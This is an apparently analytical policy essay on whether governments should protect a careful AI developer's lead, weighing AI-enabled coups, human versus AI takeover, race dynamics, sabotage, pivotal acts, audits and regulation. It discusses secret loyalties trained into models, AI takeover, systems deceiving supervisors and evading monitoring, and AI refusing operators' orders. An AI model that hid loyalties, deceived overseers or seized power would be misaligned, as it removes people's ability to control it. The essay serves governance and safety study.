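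But Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers rather than shield the leader. They warn that concentration can raise prices, spread one model's faults through the whole economy, and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees. Capture seems especially likely if there is only one frontier developer, because nearly everyone who understood the leading AI would have learned about it by working there. A water regulator, by contrast, can hire engineers from many water companies.

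Aschenbrenner's plan also needs a government that would use its lead well. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States.

### How a lead becomes political power

Seizing power illegally has usually required the help of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak the plan and workers can strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's jobs. The head of a company or government could make AI workers loyal to one person instead of to the law. Somebody could also train a secret loyalty into a model that other people trust. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning or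 designing weapons.

A lead makes sole access more likely. If several organisations have similar AI, anyone at one of them who plots a coup has to defeat equally capable systems defending the others. If one developer is a year ahead, nobody else has a comparable defence. The leader could also sell models with a secret loyalty to ministries, banks and the armed forces, all of which would want the best available. These customers might not notice anything wrong until the models stopped obeying them.

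Alignment doesn't prevent a developer from using its AI to seize power, and could even make it easier. A misaligned system might ruin a coup by pursuing its own goals, but a system that reliably does what its developer intends would also carry out the developer's illegal orders. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) compare the problem to that of soldiers given illegal orders, and argue that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Such principles would have to be narrow, because a system that could refuse any order it disliked would also be hard to correct.

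### One national project or several companies?

A government could protect a lead by merging the leading companies into a single project. It would then have fewer developers to watch, but the people who control the army and the police might also end up controlling the AI.

| | One national project | Several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to skip alignment | Low at home, though foreign rivals remain | High if they are close together |
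| Protection of model weights | One set, with government security | Several sets, with uneven security |
| Exposure to a military attack | High, because one strike could stop the work | Lower, because the work is spread out |
| Who could misuse the AI | A few officials, who might also command troops | A few executives at each company |
| Who could resist them | Nobody at home with comparable AI | The other companies, if they are close behind |

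With several companies, more people might attempt a coup, but more could also stop one. Suppose the leaders of each company have a 1% chance of trying to seize power, and an attempt succeeds 60% of the time if nobody else has comparable AI. With one company, the risk of a successful coup is 0.6%. With three, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3%. If the other companies' AI reduced the success rate to 10%, the total risk would be about 0.3%. Three companies would be safer than one as long as the success rate fell below about 20%.

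Other companies can check a leader that plots to seize power only if they would defend the law instead of joining the plot or waiting to see who won. They would also have to be close behind the leader, which is dangerous if they are careless. A careful company in second place is a useful check, so protection that holds back only careless developers is better than protection for one favoured company. But holding back only the careless is harder to arrange, because somebody has to decide who is careful.

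### Would a takeover by people be worse than one by AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that it would be worse for humans to take over the world than for AI to do so, though many people assume the opposite. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, while developers spend a lot of effort rewarding AI for being kind and honest. Developers can also monitor an AI system much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

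Davidson compares the kind of person who would seize the world with the kind of AI system that would, rather than an average person with an average system. The person is probably unusually selfish, and might be vengeful or sadistic. The AI system would clearly have failed to learn to accept human control, but might still have learned some decent values. Davidson also expects such a system to be extremely capable, and so less likely than a human ruler to make a disastrous mistake.

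He also gives reasons for doubt. Future systems may get most of their later training from automated tasks that reward finishing the job, and relatively little from tasks that reward kindness. They might then use the future for things people would find worthless. And a human ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raise the more basic objection that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, whereas many unintended AI goals could lead to extinction as a side effect. People who survive under a tyrant also have some chance of a better government later. Another commenter replies that survival isn't guaranteed under a dictator either, because one with absolute power might replace most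 people with AI companions and servants.

One commenter thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both the chance of a takeover and how bad the AI's values would be. When only careful developers align their systems, the AI most likely to take over comes from a laggard that skipped the hard work of alignment. Davidson's argument is weakest for that AI. The laggard may have trained it to be polite, since customers notice rudeness, but politeness is weak evidence of what it would do with unlimited power. A takeover by such an AI therefore seems worse on average than one by a careful developer's leaders, though a sufficiently cruel leader could be worse than the AI.

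A human takeover that was a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and ended all risk of one could still do more harm than it prevented, even if the average risk of an AI takeover were above 10%. Some people conclude the opposite from this ranking, but according to a reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, the risk is probably lower than average in the worlds where a coup succeeds. People plotting a coup have to trust their AI, and can't easily get other people to watch it, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI gives them power instead of keeping it, alignment was probably going well. Suppose the average risk is 20%, but only 5% in the worlds where a coup succeeds. If an AI takeover does 100 units of harm, the coup does 10 units of harm to prevent an expected 5.

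### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that protecting a careful developer's lead cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by a laggard from 10% to 6%, but raises the chance of an illegitimate seizure of power from 2% to 5%. Because protection removes 4 percentage points of one risk and adds 3 of the other, it is worthwhile only if a seizure would be less than 4/3 as bad as the catastrophe.

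Now suppose that the leader hurries to keep its lead, and that this adds 2 points of catastrophic risk from its own systems. The net reduction in catastrophic risk falls to 2 points, and protection pays only if a seizure is less than 2/3 as bad as the catastrophe. In general, the condition is

r < (L − H)/S,

where L is the reduction in risk from laggards, H is the risk added by hurrying, and S is the increase in the chance of a seizure. The original levels of risk, 10% and 2%, don't matter by themselves.

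The next table starts from a break-even ratio of 2/3 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even ratio if halved | Break-even ratio if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk from laggards | 4 points | 0 | 2 |
| Risk added by hurrying | 2 points | 1 | 0 |
| Increase in the chance of a seizure | 3 points | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The most important factor is how much protecting the lead would reduce the risk from laggards. If protection lowers that risk by only 2 percentage points, it isn't worthwhile, however mild a seizure of power would be. There is still little evidence about how large this reduction would be.

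When the other inputs are close to their starting values, the decision depends on how bad a seizure of power would be compared with the catastrophe. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad should support protection, but someone who thinks it would be equally bad should oppose it. A brief seizure that courts later reverse is much less bad than a permanent one. If half of all seizures were permanent and as bad as the catastrophe, and the other half were a tenth as bad, the average seizure would be 0.55 times as bad as the catastrophe, and protection would be barely worthwhile.

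The case for protecting a lead is therefore much weaker when the leader speeds up to stay ahead than when it stays ahead because others have slowed down. If the leader doesn't hurry at all, the ratio returns to 4/3.

### A race that defeats itself

The calculation leaves out how other countries would respond. Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They accept its assumptions that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But if both are true, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival and might attack the project.

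A long lead gives a careful developer time to work on safety, but it also gives a rival more reason to use force. On one account, the United States could avoid provoking a Chinese attack in three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard for a project that needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

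The leader needs security because its lead disappears if spies can steal its work. But security also leaves the rival with fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 units if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

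This result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 units instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival wouldn't race before choosing not to race itself. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever it expected the rival to do. National leaders might also value victory more than their citizens do, since they would personally control what the country won.

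*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies these values in a model of two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, and they are nearly level, both race. In some cases between these, they pause only if they trust each other. In other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and doesn't fear a catastrophe enough to give it up.

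That last case gives the best reason to protect a lead, because the leader's restraint alone won't stop the laggard. Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain if losing the race is less damaging. A leader could reduce the damage by sharing medicines, profits or access to its models. Protection that seems designed to keep a rival permanently behind would increase it.

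### When rivals use sabotage or force

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states would respond to any bid for dominance in AI by sabotaging it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might first disrupt training with covert cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if the cyberattacks failed. Fear of such attacks would discourage every state from trying to dominate.

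The threat of sabotage matters because the danger of AI may not deter racing by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits can expect to survive. Suppose launching a nuclear first strike takes 10 units from the attacker, and the strike works half the time. If it fails, retaliation takes another 100. The attacker would need to gain at least 120 units from success to make the strike worthwhile, or 1,020 if retaliation took 1,000. In the AI race, a country that holds back can still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. Sabotage would add a penalty that the country could avoid by holding back.

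Even a careful leader could face sabotage from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, while a state that keeps control of a very powerful system threatens its rivals' survival. So better alignment might not reassure China about an American project, or the United States about a Chinese one. Sabotage could even make the AI less safe if it corrupted a training run and the developer didn't notice.

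*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Both conditions are doubtful. Capable AI could run in many scattered data centres, and much of the progress comes from ideas, which satellites can't detect. If a project were secure against cyberattack, a rival would have to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a nuclear-armed country.

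Rendall and colleagues think leaders might well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they don't rule out such a war, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

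Even a small risk of war lowers the break-even ratio. If protection added a one-percentage-point risk of a war half as bad as the catastrophe, the ratio would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leader could reduce the risk of war by convincing its adversaries that it wouldn't use its AI to trample them. A company's promise would hardly be enough, because its government could later take control of the models.

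### Stopping other projects by force

A leader could also use its AI to shut down laggards' projects, for instance by hacking their data centres. Writers on AI safety call such a decisive step a "pivotal act". Its defenders argue that dangerous AI will keep spreading to new developers until it reaches one careless enough to cause a catastrophe. If milder defences can't stop that developer's system, they say, somebody has to stop the project before the system exists. In the least intrusive version, the leader's AI would disable dangerous new systems and otherwise leave people alone.

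Critics reply that other countries could not know the leader's AI would stop there. They would have to trust both the leader's intentions and its alignment work. Many would see the plan as an attempt at conquest and might attack before the AI was ready. The plan could also discredit warnings about AI, because people would suspect that the leader had exaggerated the danger as an excuse to rule them.

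One operation would probably not be enough. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The leader would then have to monitor ordinary computers everywhere for as long as the danger lasted. An organisation able to do that would have much of what it needed for a permanent dictatorship.

Force is easier to justify against one identified AI system that has already escaped control, if a lawful authority orders the operation and can end it. A company that decided on its own to disable every competitor would have no obvious stopping point.

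### Can a company's own governance restrain it?

Anthropic is a test case for whether a leading developer's own governance could prevent a seizure of power. Its oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, which gives the company some protection against investors who want it to take more risks.

The trust does less to restrain the company's leaders. It could appoint directors who oppose them, but the trustees can act only on what they know about the company's AI. If the leaders and the trustees agreed on a dangerous course, the board probably wouldn't stop them.

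Corporate votes also work only while people and machines obey the result. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal would have little effect if the company's AI workers continued to take orders from that person. A board also can't stop a government from taking over the company. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic's governance isn't strong enough to justify protecting its lead without outside checks. Still, most companies have nothing like the trust, and the weaknesses aren't evidence that Anthropic's leaders want more power.

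Other checks could help:

| Check | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits for secret loyalties | A model that secretly serves one person | Auditors may not know what would trigger the loyalty |
| Security against insiders | Staff who alter a model or take its weights | The plotters may run the security team |
| Approval by several people for dangerous uses | A plot by one leader | They may all depend on that leader for their jobs |
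| Models that refuse to help anyone seize power | Illegal orders to obedient AI | Whoever controls training could remove the refusal |
| Public reports on capabilities and large uses of computing | Secret preparations | Rivals learn from the reports too |
| Equally good AI for courts, legislators and other agencies | One group's monopoly of capable AI | More copies to guard |

Audits and security are especially valuable because they make it harder for either the leader's executives or its own AI, if misaligned, to gain power. If, with all these checks in place, protection raised the chance of a seizure by one point instead of three, the break-even ratio would rise from 2/3 to 2, even with a leader that hurries. Protection would then be worthwhile even if a seizure of power were nearly twice as bad as the catastrophe.

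A government that helps a developer stay ahead can demand these checks in return. It should do so early, while the developer still needs its help with chips and security. The checks must also bind the government, since officials with sole access to the leading AI could misuse it as easily as executives could.

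## How else could the risk from laggards be reduced?

Holding laggards back gains time but doesn't make them more careful. Other remedies try to change what a laggard does, and the right one depends on whether the laggard lacks expertise, compute for safety work, or the will to use them.

### Giving away alignment methods

Leaders could help a developer that lacks expertise by publishing training data, instructions for making more of it, and tests for known faults. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, treats safety and performance as separate streams of research, so rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research secret. According to the proceedings, this separation is why commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their work on safety evaluations.

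Karnofsky expects much more overlap, in line with the safety-capability paradox that Blomquist and colleagues describe. Even evidence of a system's dangers shows how capable it is. He suggests deciding case by case, and sometimes sharing such findings only with developers that take alignment seriously. That would keep the secrets safer, but it would leave out the laggards. But some warnings seem safe to give to anyone. If a leader announced that a common way of training agents taught them to deceive their supervisors, even a fairly careless developer might change its methods, because it wouldn't want its own agents to deceive it.

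Sharing between rival countries is harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work could advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain information about building one. Rivals have managed such cooperation before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear agreements.

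*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that sharing more complex technology required the two sides to work together more closely and to trust each other more with their secrets. Alignment is probably at the complex end, since even a detailed paper can leave out what matters. Leaders would then give the least useful help to the states they trust least.

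A reckless developer may also ignore safety research that everyone else finds convincing. One argument is that publishing such research could then make matters worse, because careful developers would lose time adopting each new precaution. Reckless ones would move ahead, attract investors and use their better models to speed up their own research.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that precautions take much time. Anthropic's classifiers now add only about 1% to computing, and a developer that adopted a precaution with so little overhead would hardly fall behind. Published research therefore helps most when it reduces the work alignment takes. If it shows that alignment takes more work than people thought, only careful developers will do the extra work unless somebody makes the others do it too.

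### Who should get cheap computing?

A government could subsidise computing for developers that have too little of it for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a mathematical model to ask when this would help. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance, p, and safety, s, are

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

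X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing a developer uses for performance and for safety. α and β measure how much more computing improves safety and performance, respectively, and A and B are constants. The key number, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4, which is an 80% chance. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2.8 and the chance to 74%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 4.8 and the chance to 83%. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. Nobody has measured θ for alignment. If the alignment tax peaks at mild superintelligence, θ may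 be high when a subsidy seems most urgent.

A large enough subsidy for one developer can remove nearly all the danger, because competitors then have almost no chance of winning and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger by making the others take less care over safety to keep up.

In the model, helping the careful developer is the better choice only if its rival is far more complacent about how easy safety is and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The second condition fails when laggards can cause one too. If "careful" means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. With a comfortable lead, that developer feels less pressure to cut safety, and the careful one won't cut its own much to compete.

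The work by Jensen and colleagues is weak evidence for subsidising laggards. They checked their claims by computer for selected values but did not prove them. Also, the developers in their model value safety only because they would lose money or the prize in a disaster. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake would behave differently.

A real laggard could also divert the help. If it uses 10,000 of its own chips for safety and a government lends it 5,000 more, it can move 5,000 of its own to training and do no more safety work than before. The government could instead run the tests itself on its own chips. Or it could offer a discount only to developers that commit to a certain level of safety, an idea that Jensen and colleagues leave for future work.

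### The White House accord

Manuals and chips do little to reduce the risk from a laggard that doesn't want to align its system. The US government's main response to such developers so far is a set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". He signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

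Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
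3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

On paper, the accord covers much of what a laggard would be tempted to skip, including monitoring internal work that customers never see. But it has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

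xAI's signature may matter most, because it seems to have so few safety staff that it would need to hire people just to fill the second layer. The accord doesn't reach Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but unlike American nuclear operators, they don't share the bill for one another's accidents, so they have less reason to put pressure on a careless member.

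Outside assessment has begun at the companies that were already most open to it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several organisations about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams have. These programmes could show laggards what a serious audit looks like, but they don't require laggards to have one.

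### Binding law and the Paris Call

Some governments require AI developers to take safety measures. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and it protects staff who raise concerns. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

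Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Laggards it could reach | Main gap |
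|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | xAI and Meta, if they count as laggards | Companies that didn't sign |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Any company offering a powerful model in the EU, including Chinese ones | Military systems, and companies with no assets in Europe |
| California's law | $1 million per violation | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller companies escape most duties, and each developer writes its own framework |
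| New York's law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much the same companies as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Paris Call | None | Only companies that chose to sign | The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign |

None of the five restricts speed. Their penalties also differ greatly in how well they could deter a company. For example, a laggard with $10 billion in annual revenue might gain $200 million by skipping ten weeks of audits. A $1 million penalty in California would be 0.5% of that gain, so the company could just pay it. The EU's maximum penalty would be $300 million, which would outweigh the gain if the company had more than a two-thirds chance of having to pay it. Regulators can raise that chance through audits, even though audits don't slow a race in Gan's model.

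Heavy penalties can backfire as well. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Han and others in which taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development both reduce risk under certain conditions. In that model, only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. A company might also keep a model for internal use to avoid duties that apply on release. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models too.

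Congress was considering stronger rules in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which independent organisations would audit only the top laboratories. A separate Senate proposal would reportedly let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought it would be hard to pass anything soon. A law that covers only the top laboratories would spare small companies the expense of audits, but would miss a laggard until it had nearly caught up.

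### Making victory less valuable

Companies could reduce the reward for winning the AI race instead of punishing carelessness. Under a Windfall Clause, each company promises to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and could afford safety of only 0.4, because a runner-up valued a rival's success at half its own. Now suppose that all companies pledge half the prize to causes they like, and value each donated dollar at 80 cents. Winning safely is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. Losing to a safe winner is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.65. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has no reason to undercut it as long as

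0.9(s − 0.2) ≤ 0.65s, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.72.

The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. Both companies also expect to do better, because a shared prize is worth more to them than one they would probably destroy. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, so a single company that dismissed the danger could block it. A winner with enough wealth and power might also disrupt the courts and keep the money. The pledge therefore suits laggards that fear a catastrophe but are more afraid of losing to a competitor.

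### Limits that bind the leaders

A leader that asks laggards to accept limits is more convincing if it accepts some itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

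Each developer would promise not to pass a set limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Perplexity is another way to express this loss. A model that always split its probability equally among ten possible next words would have a perplexity of 10.

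Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

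Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, and a developer can change the number by adjusting its training or the format of the test. A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

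| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Developers also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems the better approach, although companies would have more measures to dispute.

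If the leaders stop at such a limit and a laggard three months behind doesn't, the laggard could pass them within about three months, though it might take longer without the leaders' newer models to copy. The leaders could use that time to press for a common rule, but they couldn't stay at the limit for long without one.

American competition law may also hinder a coordinated pause. Yildirim reports that some legal experts think such a pause could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or grant waivers, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, didn't expect to need a waiver and pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that ask for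 both regulation and an exemption from competition law. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that could restrain a reckless newcomer could also shut out a careful one. Letting outsiders write the rule would reduce that danger.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

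If developers kept promises to stop competing and join a safety-conscious rival that was ahead, fewer developers would be in a position to skip alignment. With a 10% chance that each developer skips it, going from five independent developers to four reduces the chance that at least one does from 41% to 34%. The developer that stopped could also bring its chips and researchers to the project it joined. But each developer would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and ahead, and a reckless developer is the least likely to concede either point. Merging projects would also concentrate power.

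OpenAI's promise to step aside had largely faded by 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noted that the new principles don't mention stepping aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise, but relying on it would be unwise.

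### A state that refuses to join

The state that refuses international oversight may be the one leading in AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the American delegation rejected global governance of AI that February. Other countries can hardly fine the US government or audit its classified systems, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI built only for military use.

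Domestic law could do more. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive the accord's four layers when the military buys a model, but it could not do so if Congress wrote them into a statute that also covered military suppliers. This depends on legislators willing to restrain their own armed forces, and China has no independent legislature that could do it.

Published alignment methods can reach even a state that won't sign an agreement. Its engineers can use them in secret, without admitting to a problem or letting in inspectors. That helps if the state wants a system that obeys but doesn't know how to build one. Warnings about particular faults could also be published, or sent through the incident channel that the United States and China have announced.

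If a state knows how to align its system but won't take the time to do it, it needs a reason to stop racing. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology if the laggard leaves the race. The leader has an incentive to offer this only if the two aren't too close. A state that is years behind might accept medicines, cheap access to models and help with its power stations. One that is three months behind may prefer to try to win, and could take the technology and keep racing in secret. Chip controls could still delay that state, but they wouldn't align the system it eventually built.
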